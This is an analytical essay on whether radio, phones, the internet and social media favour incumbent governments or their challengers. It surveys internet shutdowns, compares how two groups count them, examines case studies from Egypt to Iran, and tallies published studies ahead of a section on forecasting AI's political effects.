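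The Iranian government relied much more on force. Security forces killed hundreds of protesters and arrested thousands, and the authorities restricted internet access. The street protests had largely faded by early 2023. Ali Khamenei, Iran's leader since 1989, was still in office at the end of 2025, although new protests over the economy had just begun.

### What survival shows

All three regimes were still in power at the end of 2025, which is evidence that protests organised or publicised on social media need not bring down a capable autocracy. It is much weaker evidence that social media helped them survive, because most autocracies survive from one year to the next anyway.

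By the end of 2025, Russia's regime had lasted 14 years since the 2011 protests, China's 16 years since Weibo's launch and Iran's three years since Amini's death, or 33 years in total. If each regime normally had a 3% chance of falling in any year, the chance of all three surviving would be 0.97^33, or about 37%. It would be 13% if social media had doubled the yearly risk to 6%, and 61% if social media had halved it. Their survival is therefore some evidence against a large increase in risk, but it is hardly any help in telling a modest benefit to incumbents from no effect.

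Even that calculation is too favourable to incumbents, because Russia, China and Iran all have governments that lasted long enough to adapt. It leaves out rulers like President Viktor Yanukovych of Ukraine. Opposition leaders there used Twitter and Facebook to call for protests in November 2013, and he fled the following February.

The three governments also had ways to adapt that weak states often lack. Russia could pressure VK's owner, and China could make Weibo censor its users, because both companies were domestic. Iran had less control over Twitter, but its security forces were willing and able to suppress protests across the country. A weak state whose citizens use Facebook and WhatsApp has no domestic company to control and may not be able to rely on its police, so it may cut off access altogether.

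## Internet shutdowns

Cutting people off from the internet takes much less skill than filtering what they read online. An *internet shutdown* is a deliberate disruption of internet access or of particular platforms, usually on a government's orders. The authorities can cut every connection, slow connections until they are useless (throttling), or block services such as WhatsApp. A shutdown can cover a whole country or a few villages, and the authorities often cut mobile data while leaving fixed lines working for banks and ministries.

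Togo combined two of these methods in 2025, according to *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, March 2026), the annual report of the digital rights group Access Now. After protests against a new constitution broke out on 26 June, the authorities blocked Facebook, Signal, Telegram and YouTube, in some cases for three months. They also slowed the internet from 9 a.m. to midnight every day from 1 July to 5 September.

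### How governments get operators to comply

Private companies own many networks, but they need a licence from the state, and the police can reach their offices, equipment and staff. When Egypt's government ordered mobile companies to suspend service in January 2011, Vodafone said Egyptian law required it to obey. In March 2025 Papua New Guinea's police minister blocked Facebook for two days under a 2024 national security law, citing misinformation and pornography. The block coincided with the prime minister's scheduled court appearance in a corruption case.

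A government can more easily get providers to comply with a shutdown order where a few gateways carry all of the country's foreign traffic. A CPH Tech Policy Brief (2024) by the political scientist Anita Gohdes gives the examples of Syria, which in 2011 depended mainly on one state-owned provider, and Iran, whose access to the global internet still runs through two entities. In 2012 the monitoring company Renesys judged that 132 countries were at severe or significant risk of a shutdown because they had so few providers. Russia has many more providers, and each carries out the government's blocking orders itself, so a service may be unreachable on one network and work on another.

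Iran has also changed how it shuts down the internet. Internet providers announce the routes by which other networks can reach them. In November 2019 Iranian providers withdrew many of these announcements, which cut most people off for about six days and was obvious to anyone monitoring the routes. In June 2025 they left the announcements in place and blocked the traffic instead. According to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026), this reduced international traffic by about 90% while the country still looked connected to conventional monitoring systems. Iran also has a domestic network that can keep some local services running when the global internet is off. A shutdown of the same length would do more damage in a country whose banks and hospitals rely on foreign servers.

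Satellite internet bypasses the gateways, so authorities target the equipment and its owners. Authorities and some armed groups cut off satellite access 14 times in seven countries in 2025, up from four times in 2024. In Myanmar they closed cafés that used Starlink, confiscated terminals and arrested their owners. Iran made it a crime to buy, sell or use unauthorised terminals.

### Why the two main counts differ

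Rosson and Anthonio's count for Access Now is at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. The Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes open access to the internet, recorded 916 in 61 countries from 2019 to 2025, according to Mitchell's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025*. Access Now found almost as many in three years (906) as the Internet Society found in seven.

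Access Now's *keepiton data methodology* and the Internet Society's *Pulse Shutdown Tracker Methodology* start from the same definition of a shutdown but apply different rules.

| | Access Now | Internet Society |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked platforms | Any platform where users can message one another, even if the block is local | Only nationwide blocks of one of the country's ten most popular web services |
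| A block that lasts for years | Counts once for every year | Counts once |
| Repeated cuts during one exam period | Usually count as one | Appear to count separately |
| Air strikes and cyberattacks on networks | Count if someone intended the disruption | Mostly left out |

Access Now's 2025 figures include 94 platform blocks in 40 countries, many of which the Internet Society would leave out. But Access Now records fewer exam shutdowns, because it counts all of a country's shutdowns in one exam period as a single shutdown. Several governments switch off the internet to stop students cheating. Iraq did so nationwide 36 times in 2025 and another 16 times in its Kurdish region, which Access Now counts as six shutdowns. Access Now counted 11 exam shutdowns worldwide that year, while the Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) gives 59.

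Access Now and the Internet Society can disagree about whether a shutdown happened. On 23 October 2025, while officials in Cameroon were counting votes from a disputed election, the internet went down across much of the country for 17 hours. Operators blamed a fault where an undersea cable comes ashore. Access Now counts this as a shutdown, partly because service returned so quickly, whereas the Internet Society treats the cause as unresolved.

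Neither series measures the trend well. Access Now's partners have become better at finding shutdowns, and the group adds old cases as it learns of them. India had 65 shutdowns in 2025, its lowest total since 2017, and they are easy to count because Indian law requires officials to publish their orders. Myanmar had 95 recorded shutdowns, but the true number is probably much higher because the war makes local cuts hard to verify. China had two, since its government already controls what people can reach online and seldom needs to cut off access.

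Most shutdowns are not attempts to save a national government. Of the 916 shutdowns in the Internet Society's data, 70.8% lasted a day or less. India accounted for 404, nearly all of them limited to particular districts or regions. In Access Now's data for 2025, 125 shutdowns were related to armed conflict, 64 to protests or political instability, and 12 to elections. Six of the election cases were also counted under protests.

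Shutdowns may also spread between neighbouring countries. From 2020 to 2025, a country with no earlier shutdown on record had a 9.5% chance of imposing its first in a given year if a bordering country had a shutdown the year before, and about a 1% chance otherwise. But neighbours often share wars and crises, so they may be responding to the same events rather than copying one another.

### Egypt, 2011

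The best-known argument that shutdowns backfire comes from Egypt. Protests against President Hosni Mubarak began on 25 January 2011. Early on 28 January, his government cut the internet and mobile phone networks across the country. Protests in Cairo had centred on Tahrir Square, but that day they broke out all over the city. By six in the evening protesters had overwhelmed the police, and the government called in the army. Mubarak resigned on 11 February.

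Hassanpour (2017), in *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest*, compares the protests of 25 January and 28 January, using dozens of emails that organisers sent before the first protest and a minute-by-minute account of that day. He argues that the shutdown spread the protests out and made them harder to contain.

Hassanpour's explanation is that the blackout changed who people heard from. Suppose a shopkeeper will join a protest if at least 30% of the people she is in touch with have joined. Two of her ten contacts are protesting, so she stays at home. The blackout then cuts her off from six distant contacts, none of whom is protesting. Two of the four neighbours she can still talk to are protesting, which is 50%, so she joins. But if the two protesters were among the distant contacts, the blackout would leave her in touch with no protesters. In this theory, a shutdown can therefore raise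 or lower protest. Hassanpour also thinks that the blackout angered people who had been indifferent to politics and sent others outside to find out what was going on.

The comparison between the two days is weak evidence for this. 28 January was a Friday, and activists had already called for mass protests after midday prayers, so large crowds would have left mosques across Cairo whether or not phones were working. Tunisians had also driven out their president two weeks earlier. One city and two days are too little data to separate these causes from the blackout. CBS News reported the research as an argument that governments that cut off information are "signing their own death warrants", which is far more than the evidence supports. The evidence does cast doubt on whether a shutdown can stop a protest that people have already planned for a known time and familiar places.

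The army mattered at least as much. It did not fire on the crowds and stayed largely neutral until the generals pushed Mubarak out. He had restored the internet on 2 February, nine days before he fell.

### Killing during blackouts in Syria

Syria's uprising also began in 2011 and turned into a civil war. The government switched off the internet nationwide seven times between 2011 and 2014. Gohdes (2015), in *Pulling the plug*, compared the dates of these blackouts with daily records of government killings. Killings rose significantly during blackouts, mainly in areas where government forces were fighting the armed opposition. Gohdes concludes that the army timed blackouts to coincide with offensives, when rebels most needed to coordinate.

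A blackout could also hide killings, so that a larger share of deaths goes unrecorded. Gohdes estimated how many deaths had gone unrecorded by comparing several lists of victims. The simplest version of this method uses two lists. If one has 60 names, the other has 50, and 30 names are on both, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30, or 100. The two lists together contain 80 different people, so about 20 deaths are missing from both. Gohdes found no support for the idea that the unrecorded share rose during blackouts.

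Reporting bias therefore does not seem to distort the result much. The blackouts may still have caused little of the extra killing, because the same commanders probably planned both. The study measures violence rather than military success, so it does not show whether the offensives went better with the internet off.

Gohdes (2020), in *Repression Technology*, later examined areas where the government left the internet on, using software to sort descriptions of killings into targeted ones, in which the government chose the victim, and indiscriminate ones, such as the shelling of a neighbourhood. A larger share of killings was targeted where people had better internet access than where the government had slowed or cut the connection. Activists organised online, and security forces read their messages, used spyware and forced detainees to hand over their passwords. Internet access made less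 difference where the government had soldiers and informers on the ground, since it already knew whom to look for.

This implies that a shutdown, while it hampers the opposition, also deprives the government of intelligence, much as the Taliban's night-time closure of phone towers stopped villagers from calling in tips. But the correlation could instead arise because the government left the internet on in places it felt confident of controlling, where it could pick out individual opponents anyway, and cut it in places it was about to bombard.

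Iran seems to have had a different motive in November 2019, when it shut down the internet for about a week during protests over fuel prices. In the policy brief, Gohdes argues that the blackout was meant to hide security forces' violence and frighten witnesses into staying silent even after the connection returned. That motive is compatible with the Syrian result, because a government can try to hide killings and fail. In a worldwide comparison, Gohdes also found that nationwide disruptions were associated with more state violence.

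President Bashar al-Assad's government survived all seven blackouts and fell to a rebel offensive in December 2024. Russian and Iranian military support explains its survival until then much better than its control of the internet does.

### Protest under shutdowns in India and Africa

India's many local shutdowns allow comparisons that a single national blackout does not. Rydzak (2019), in *Of Blackouts and Bandhs*, studied protest below the national level and found that people who lost their connection tended to replace peaceful tactics with violent ones, which need less communication and coordination. Shutdowns sometimes disrupted peaceful protest, but this effect was "highly inconsistent". A shutdown meant to restore order may therefore make protest more violent.

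Rydzak, Karanja and Opiyo (2020) also find, in a study of African countries, that cutting off information can backfire. The response depended on how many people had been online, how widely they used social media and how well organised the movement was. A movement with strong local branches can carry on without phones. In Ethiopia, one of the countries studied, protests spread in 2016 over political reform, drought and the treatment of the Oromo, the largest ethnic group. The government repeatedly cut the internet during this period, but the protests continued, and the prime minister resigned in February 2018. His party coalition chose an Oromo politician from its own ranks to succeed him, so the ruling group initially kept power by changing its leader.

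Organisation also seems to have mattered in India in 2020 and 2021, when farmers camped outside Delhi for about a year to oppose three farming laws. The authorities cut the internet around the camps. *Digital Barricades and Blackouts* (Madapathi, 2024) examines how shutdowns became a common response to unrest in India. The farmers had unions, kitchens and a fixed place to meet, and the government repealed the laws in November 2021, though it stayed in office.

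Officials shut down the internet where they expect the worst trouble, which complicates all these studies. Suppose a tense district has a 60% chance of a riot and a calm one has a 10% chance. If officials cut access in every tense district and no calm ones, riots will be six times as common under shutdowns even if shutdowns have no effect. Reporting bias pushes the other way, because journalists hear about fewer protests while the network is off, and nobody knows which distortion is larger.

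*Disconnecting Dissent*, a more recent paper, criticises earlier research for doing little about this beyond controlling for previous protest, and suggests that selection may account for the apparent backlash. When officials cut off a district, some people near its border still pick up a signal from towers in the next district. The paper compares them with people who live under the same order and in the same tense area but can't get online. This isolates the loss of access much better than comparing tense districts with calm ones. However, it measures only a relative effect, which will understate the effect of a complete blackout if news spreads from the people who can get online.

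### Recent crises with a shutdown

The outcomes below are for the government in office when the shutdown began, except in Myanmar, where the army was then seizing power.

| Crisis | Shutdown | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, 2024 | Nearly all access from 18 July, with mobile data off until 28 July; again on 4–5 August | Prime minister fled on 5 August |
| Nepal, 2025 | 26 platforms, 4–8 September | Prime minister resigned on 9 September |
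| Tanzania, 2025 | Nationwide for five days from the election on 29 October | President won another term |
| Uganda, 2026 | Internet access and social media around the election on 15 January | President won a seventh term |
| Iran, 2026 | Nationwide, 8–25 January and 1 March–26 May | January protests did not bring down the government |
| Myanmar, since 2021 | Social media since February 2021, plus many local cuts | Army still held the capital at the end of 2025, amid civil war |

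In Bangladesh, students began protesting in July 2024 against a quota that reserved government jobs for the descendants of independence fighters. The government of Sheikh Hasina, who had been prime minister for 15 years, responded with lethal force and an internet blackout. The protests resumed once people were back online, and protesters now demanded that she resign. By 5 August, the army was unwilling to enforce a curfew against the crowds marching on the capital. The shutdown may have delayed her fall a little. Her successors later proposed a law to ban shutdowns.

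Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms because they had failed to register under new rules. The ban set off mass protests by young people who were already angry about corruption. According to Rosson and Anthonio, security forces killed more than 75 people and injured more than 2,000, although other accounts count prisoners and people who died in fires among the dead. The government lifted the ban on 8 September, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned the next day. Because the ban came before the mass protests, the danger they posed cannot explain why the government imposed it. Nepal is therefore better evidence of a backlash than Egypt, although its government blocked platforms rather than the whole internet.

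The two East African presidents faced elections on known dates. In Tanzania the authorities had already barred or jailed President Samia Suluhu Hassan's main rivals. When protests broke out on election day, the authorities cut the internet, imposed a curfew and shot protesters. The activist Maria Sarungi Tsehai says the security forces killed thousands. People recorded what they saw and sent it abroad in small batches, and more came out when the connection returned. Officials declared that Hassan had won almost 98% of the vote. In Uganda, President Yoweri Museveni had been in power for 40 years, and there were reports of fraud in his re-election. The police and army stayed loyal in both countries, and neither president was in obvious danger of losing office before the shutdown.

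Iran's January shutdown came during economic protests that had begun at the end of 2025. By 12 February a US-based rights group had confirmed 7,002 deaths and was investigating more than 11,730 others. The government was still in place when the United States and Israel began a military campaign against it at the end of February, and the second shutdown began on 1 March. What happened to Iran's rulers after the campaign began is weak evidence about whether shutdowns defeat protests. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (2026) uses probes of every Iranian network from five places around the world to date the end of the second shutdown to 26 May. The Internet Society's August report describes a single shutdown that began on 8 January and was still going on. The probes are the better evidence for the dates. They also showed an abrupt, centrally coordinated return of service,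 so somebody in Iran still controlled the national network in May.

Myanmar's army cut communications while arresting the elected leaders on 1 February 2021, and it blocked Facebook the next day. Those first cuts helped the army, then a challenger inside the state, seize power. The army has been the incumbent since then, and it imposed 76 of the country's 95 recorded shutdowns in 2025. Eight other actors, including resistance forces, imposed the rest. The shutdowns have not kept the army from losing large areas to armed groups, some of which shut down satellite links themselves to stop people from leaking information to the military.

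The Democratic Republic of the Congo is a better example of a weak state. On 23 January 2025 its government shut down the internet in Goma, the largest city in the east, as M23 rebels advanced. The rebels took the city within days, but President Félix Tshisekedi stayed in power in the capital, more than 1,500 kilometres away. The shutdown mainly hurt civilians, who needed to know where it was safe to go, and the aid agencies trying to reach them.

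### Crises without a shutdown

Governments have also fallen while the internet stayed on. In January 2011 Tunisia's president, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, fled without having shut down the internet, although his officials had long blocked websites. In Madagascar, young people began protesting in September 2025 over power and water cuts. An army unit joined them, and soldiers took power on 14 October. Rosson and Anthonio list no shutdown there in 2025.

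They list no shutdown in Morocco either, where a youth movement that organised on the chat platform Discord began protesting about hospitals and schools the same month. The government promised more spending, and the king and the prime minister stayed in office. Most of the protesters did not demand an end to the monarchy, so the king was in less danger than Madagascar's president.

Kenya is harder to classify. In June 2024, protesters against a tax bill stormed parliament, and the internet slowed badly the same day. The government had said it would not cut access, and operators blamed undersea cables, but the Internet Society considers a shutdown likely. President William Ruto withdrew the bill and stayed in office.

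These examples, which were not chosen at random, show that governments can survive or fall with the internet on or off. In Egypt, Bangladesh and Madagascar, soldiers' refusal to protect the ruler affected the outcome more than whether the internet was on.

### Why raw survival rates mislead

Suppose a researcher compared how often governments fell with and without a shutdown across all recent crises. The result could be wrong in either direction, as two invented examples of 200 crises each show.

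| | Fell, with a shutdown | Fell, without one |
|---|---|---|
| **Example A:** mild crises | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Severe crises | 40 of 80 (50%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| All crises | 41 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| **Example B:** loyal army | 8 of 80 (10%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Wavering army | 10 of 20 (50%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| All crises | 18 of 100 | 33 of 100 |

In example A, shutdowns make a government less likely to fall in both mild and severe crises. But governments mostly use them in severe crises, so those that cut access fall twice as often overall as those that don't. In example B, shutdowns make a government more likely to fall whether its army is loyal or wavering. But they appear to protect governments, because those with loyal armies use them most. Telecom operators obey these governments, and their police can clear the streets while the network is down.

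Both patterns probably occur. Hasina's blackout in Bangladesh resembles the severe crises in example A, while Hassan and Museveni resemble the rulers with loyal armies in example B. A researcher who mainly studies uprisings would tend to conclude that shutdowns fail, while one who mainly studies elections would tend to conclude that they work. A fair comparison would require measuring how severe each crisis was and how loyal the army was before the shutdown began. Loyalty is very hard to measure because soldiers hide their doubts until they act on them.

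Some crises also never enter the data. If a government cuts access on the morning of a planned protest and few people turn up, nobody records a threat to its survival, so the shutdown isn't counted as a success. Angola's cut in July 2025 was not missed in this way, because riots over fuel prices broke out later that month.

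## How often incumbents gained: counting the cases

The effect of shutdowns on a government's survival is still unknown, because rulers impose them at unusual moments. The effects of the media themselves are easier to classify, since most studies estimate how access to a medium changed votes, opinions, protest or violence.

The table counts a medium as a gain for the incumbent if the outcome moved in the direction the government wanted, and as a gain for the challenger if it moved the other way. This rule is loose, since it counts RTLM's recruitment of killers as a gain for Rwanda's government, which was about to lose the war. The last column gives the position five years later, which for Iraq and Afghanistan means the position of the state that the insurgents were fighting.

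| Medium and place | Who controlled the content | Weak state | Outcome and size of effect | Side favoured | Still in power five years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, Germany, 1930 and 1933 | Government | No | Nazi vote −4.1 points, then +2.9 | Incumbent | No, then yes |
| RTLM, Rwanda, 1994 | Hard-liners in government | Partly | About 10% of perpetrators | Incumbent | No |
| Radio Rwanda, 2013–14 | Government | No | Work partners chosen from the other ethnic group +16 points | Incumbent | Yes |
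| Radio appeals to the LRA, 2008–15 | Local stations, charities, UN | Yes | 14% of returning fighters | Incumbent | Yes (Uganda) |
| Serbian radio, Croatia, 2007 | Foreign state | No | Extreme nationalist vote +2.6 points | Challenger | No |
| Phones, Africa, 2008–10 | Users | Mostly | Yearly chance of deadly violence +1.2 points, perhaps nearer zero | Challenger | Varied |
| Phones, 121 countries, 2007–09 | Users | Varied | Odds of ethnic conflict +21% for 10 points more coverage | Challenger | Varied |
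| Phones, Iraq, 2004–09 | Users | Yes | Attacks near new towers −40% | Incumbent | Yes |
| Phones, Afghanistan, 2012 | Users | Yes | Chance of an attack −2 points, from 4% | Incumbent | Yes |
| Phones, Africa, 1998–2012 | Users | Mostly | Protest +8% to +23% when growth falls by 4 points | Challenger | Varied |
| Phones, worldwide, 2007–14 | Users | Varied | Chance of a protest up by more than half | Challenger | Varied |
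| Mobile internet, 116 countries, 2008–17 | Mostly users | Varied | Confidence in government −2.5 points | Challenger | Varied |
| Mobile internet, South Africa, 2016 | Users | No | Ruling party's vote −3 points | Challenger | Yes |
| Mobile internet, Malawi, 2019 | Users | Partly | Ruling party's vote fell | Challenger | No |
| Internet, Malaysia, 2008 | Users | No | Ruling coalition's vote −6.6 points | Challenger | Yes |
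| VK, Russia, 2011 | Users | No | Chance of a protest +4.6 points for 10% more users (+4.3 after the 2023 correction) | Challenger | Yes |
| Weibo, China, 2009–13 | Users, under censorship | No | Spread of protest +34%, but officials gained warnings | Unclear | Yes |
| Twitter, Iran, 2022 | Users, including government supporters | No | Not measured | Unclear | Too soon |
| Shutdowns in Egypt, Syria and India | Government | Varied | No consistent effect on protest | Unclear | Varied |

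### Three counts

Three of the 19 rows have no clear winner. Incumbents gained in 6 of the other 16, or 38%.

That count includes Rwanda twice and Croatia once. Counting each country once and excluding multi-country studies puts the share of cases where incumbents gained at 50%. Incumbents gained in Germany, Rwanda, Uganda, Iraq and Afghanistan, and challengers gained in Croatia, South Africa, Malawi, Malaysia and Russia.

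Counting by medium gives a third answer, with incumbents gaining more often than their opponents in one of the four media, radio. Incumbents gained in four of the five studies of radio, two of the six of basic phones, none of the four of the internet, and not in the single scored study of social media.

| Unit | Favoured the incumbent | Share | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 6 of 16 | 38% | 18% to 62% |
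| Country | 5 of 10 | 50% | 23% to 77% |
| Medium | 1 of 4 | 25% | 3% to 72% |

The ranges come from a common shortcut for small samples, which adds two imaginary cases to each side. For the count by study, 6 of 16 becomes 8 of 20, or 40%. The standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 20), or about 0.11, and going two standard errors either way gives 18% to 62%. This range is still too narrow, because the method treats the cases as independent random draws, while several of the phone studies cover the same African countries in the same years and rely on the same companies' coverage maps.

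How the cases are coded affects the share about as much as the unit of counting does. Weidmann's work on reporting bias is a good reason to drop the African study of violence, and Bailard's result on ethnic conflict is weak. Without those two phone studies, incumbents gained in 6 of 14 cases, or 43%. Neither Rwandan study measured support for the government or its hold on power. If both are recoded as unclear and the phone studies are kept, the share is 4 of 14, or 29%.

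The link to survival is even weaker. In the single-country cases, a medium helped seven governments, counting Germany's in 1930 and 1933 separately, and two of them (29%) lost power within five years. A medium hurt five governments, and two of those (40%) lost power. The difference is in the expected direction, but one of those last two was Croatia's HDZ, which lost the 2011 election after a corruption scandal that had nothing to do with Serbian radio. Without the HDZ, the rate among governments that were hurt falls to 25%, below the 29% among those that were helped.

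### Control of the content

The counts by medium suggest that whoever controls the content gains from it. In four of the five radio studies, the people who ran the programmes got more of what they wanted. Germany is the most persuasive case, because the Nazi vote moved in opposite directions when control of the same transmitters changed hands. Studies of other dictatorships support this. Rød and Weidmann's *Empowering activists or autocrats* cites a study in which exposure to the mass media made Chinese citizens less critical of the political system, and a similar finding from Brazil's military dictatorship, where the effect of propaganda depended heavily on how much attention people paid to politics.

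Serbian radio in Croatia is the exception among the five, and propaganda also backfired in some German cities. In both places many listeners had reason to reject the message before they heard it. Broadcasts also seem to work as intended partly because researchers usually measure whatever the broadcaster was trying to change, such as denunciations in Germany or defections from the LRA. A broadcast can succeed by that measure and still harm its sender in ways nobody measured. RTLM, for example, may have lost Rwanda's government foreign support.

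Controlling a two-way medium seems to prevent losses for incumbents without winning them much support. 3G reduced government approval most where the government controlled the press but not the internet, and hardly at all where it also censored the internet. China's censorship of Weibo did not prevent all losses, since protests still spread through it.

Uncensored two-way media may also favour challengers when grievances are high. Two studies tested this directly. Manacorda and Tesei found that mobile phones increased protest in Africa only in bad economic times, and Guriev and colleagues found that 3G reduced government approval in corrupt countries but raised it in the cleanest ones. Russia after the fraudulent 2011 election also fits, but there is no estimate of VK's effect in a calmer year for comparison.

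The insurgencies in Iraq and Afghanistan are exceptions to the rule. Many people there had severe grievances against the government and phones were uncensored, yet attacks fell where coverage arrived, probably because civilians could pass on tips unseen. One possible explanation, devised after the results were known, is that uncensored phones help whoever opposes the people in control locally. In much of rural Afghanistan the Taliban taxed people and punished disobedience, so villagers needed secrecy more to resist them than to resist the government in Kabul. But this explanation fits Africa badly, because rebels held villages there too, and violence rose with coverage if it changed at all.

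The government's ability to act on a tip is probably at least as important. In all three of the table's clearly weak states where a medium helped the government, foreigners supplied much of that ability. American troops did so in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the UN and an American charity helped run the broadcasts to the LRA.

### Why better information can help either side

*Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond 2013) offers a theory of why control matters. A regime falls if enough citizens join an uprising. No citizen knows exactly how strong the regime is, so each relies on an imprecise signal. The regime can spend money on propaganda that skews every signal to make it look stronger than it is.

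Suppose a regime has a strength of 0.4 and falls if more than 40% of citizens join. Each citizen joins if her signal is below 0.5. The table shows how many join when the signals are precise (standard deviation 0.1) and when they are vague (standard deviation 1), with and without propaganda that adds 0.2 to every signal.

| Signals | Join without propaganda | Join with propaganda | Result of propaganda |
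|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 84% | 16% | Regime survives |
| Vague | 54% | 46% | Regime still falls |

When citizens receive precise signals, nearly all the signals are close together, so a small distortion by the regime leads most citizens to stay at home. When signals are vague, the same distortion changes few decisions. Edmond concludes that sufficiently precise signals make the regime harder to overthrow. In Little's model of protest, by contrast, precise information about time and place makes protest easier. The models differ because Edmond's regime can alter the information.

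Adding sources usually has the opposite effect in Edmond's model and endangers the regime, because the regime must use resources to slant each one. Suppose citizens average ten independent outlets, each as precise as the one before. The standard deviation of their averages falls to about 0.03. If the regime has the resources to slant only one outlet, the average rises by only 0.02, and more than 99% join. If it can slant all ten with the resources needed for one, fewer than 1% join. Edmond calls this exception strong economies of scale in information control.

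The example keeps the joining point at 0.5, whereas the citizens in Edmond's model know that the regime manipulates information and adjust for it. They cannot adjust fully, because a reassuring signal might come from a strong regime or from a weaker one that manipulated information heavily.

The theory fits the broad pattern well. Radio gave people a few clear signals that a government could easily slant, while the internet gave them thousands. China restored the economies of scale by making a few domestic companies censor everyone's posts. Weak states whose citizens use foreign platforms cannot do this. Zhuravskaya, Petrova and Enikolopov's 2020 review of research on the internet and politics similarly attributes many of the internet's effects to low barriers to entry and content made by users. Edmond's model leaves out the platforms that stand between the regime and its citizens and decide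 which political messages people see, a role Zhuravskaya discussed in a lecture reported in the Royal Economic Society's *Internet and political outcomes* (2026). It also leaves out surveillance and communication among citizens, so it cannot explain the results on informing.

### Comparisons across many countries

Rød and Weidmann studied autocracies from 1993 to 2010 and found no effect of the internet on democratisation. They also found that the regimes that censored the press most were more likely to adopt and expand the internet. They take this as a sign that such rulers expected to benefit. They cite the OpenNet Initiative, which tested for online censorship and found it in 28 of the 34 autocracies it examined.

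Raw comparisons can mislead because rulers who are good at controlling information may also be the keenest to build networks. The internet would then be most common under secure regimes even if it did nothing to secure them. Rød and Weidmann found that between 2006 and 2010 six autocracies with high internet use became more autocratic, while none with low use did. With so few cases, that difference could easily reflect which countries were online rather than any effect of the internet.

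Studies disagree about whether internet use increases or reduces protest in autocracies. Weidmann and Rød's 2019 book draws on a database of 19,329 protest events in 76 countries. According to a review by Pickering, it finds that greater internet use makes protests less likely to start but helps them last and spread once they do. *From the web to the streets*, which compares whole countries from 1990 to 2013, finds that internet use raises the expected number of protests in authoritarian states.

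The internet can help a government stop some protests from starting and also help the remaining ones spread. If ten protests start in a year and each sets off one more, there are 20 in all. If the internet stops two of the ten from starting but lets each of the other eight set off two more, there are 24. A government that stops more protests at the start may therefore still face more in total, and they may be harder to contain. This also fits China, where Weibo both warned officials and spread unrest.

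Evidence on mass movements seems to favour incumbents. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), the political scientist Erica Chenoweth reports that about 65% of nonviolent campaigns to overthrow a government or win independence succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34% did after 2010. Chenoweth attributes part of the fall to digital organising, which draws large crowds quickly but builds weaker organisations, and part to governments learning to respond.

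The success rate of campaigns is a poor measure of entrenchment, though, because the number of campaigns also changed. More began in the 2010s than in any earlier decade since 1900. If 20 campaigns begin in one decade and 13 succeed, the success rate is 65%. If phones then make campaigns easier to start, so that 60 begin in the next decade and 20 succeed, the rate falls to 33%, but the number of governments that lost rises by about half. To judge how secure rulers are, a forecaster needs the number of defeats per government per year.

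The largest review of research on digital media does not measure how often incumbents gained either. Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*, collected 496 articles and sorted 354 results by whether they were good or bad for democracy. Digital media were generally associated with more political participation and, less consistently, more knowledge, but also with lower trust in institutions, more polarisation and more support for populists. Only 24 of the articles isolated causal effects, and their results mostly matched this pattern.

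Whether an effect is good or bad for democracy is a separate question from whether it helps challengers or incumbents. A fall in trust counts as bad in a democracy, and Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues leave open what it means in an autocracy, but it hurts the government in both. If we sort the results by whether they help or hurt the government, those on trust, populism and protest agree with the table's rows on mobile internet. Polarisation is harder to classify because it can make a government's supporters more loyal and its opponents more hostile.

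### Unpublished results and unstudied countries

A finding of no effect is less likely to reach a journal, which would make media look more powerful than they are. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues noticed few such findings for some outcomes. They asked researchers for unpublished work through large mailing lists and received nothing that met their criteria. Such work may still exist, since people who have abandoned a project may not reply.

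They also compared studies that shared their data with studies that did not. Among outcomes such as participation and knowledge, 103 results without open data were good for democracy and 33 were bad (about 76% good). With open data, 19 were good and 14 were bad (58% good). They suggest the gap may arise because surveys of participation, which often report good effects, seldom share data. It could also mean that some of the favorable results would not hold up when checked. The studies' researchers had registered their plans in advance for only 13 of the 354 results.

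Xia, Ye and Debnath (2025), in *A Comment on "A Systematic Review of Worldwide Causal and Correlational Evidence"*, repeated the review with 110 newer papers and reproduced the main claims. But repeating the search will miss the same unpublished work, and most of the evidence is still correlational. Oswald welcomes the result in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The evidence is piling up*, but still asks "What causes what?"

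Publication bias would inflate the share of studies in which either side gained. All 16 scored studies found some effect, though a few of the effects are doubtful. If ten more studies had found no effect and gone unpublished, counting them would mean incumbents gained in 6 of 26 studies (23%) and challengers in 10 of 26 (38%).

The choice of cases is a separate source of bias. Economists studied radio in Germany and Rwanda because catastrophes followed and many people already blamed the broadcasts. Dozens of countries acquired radio in the same decades without a comparable disaster, and few of them have been studied this way. Researchers turned to VK after large protests and to Malaysia's internet after a surprising election. Counting such cases probably overstates how often a new medium changes politics at all.

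The methods add another bias. They need places the medium did not reach, so they work best while a network is half built and governments are still learning to handle it. They also need recorded votes, protests or opinions. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found few studies from Africa, and none that isolated the effect of digital media on political participation in authoritarian states in Africa or the Middle East. Rwanda's government let Blouin and Mukand work in its villages only after approving the study.

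The rulers with the firmest control of information are therefore the least likely to appear in the table. North Korea fixes radio sets to government stations and lets almost nobody use the global internet, and Eritrea has no independent broadcaster. Neither holds competitive elections or allows protests that a researcher could count. Adding ten such countries to the count by country, all scored for the incumbent, would raise the incumbents' share from 5 of 10 to 15 of 20, or 75%.

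## What the record implies for forecasts about AI

Incumbents gained in four of the five scored studies of radio but in only two of the eleven on phones, the internet and social media. A forecaster who expects AI to resemble radio would therefore start from an 80% chance that incumbents gain, compared with 18% if they expect it to resemble the later technologies.

### Radio, phones or neither

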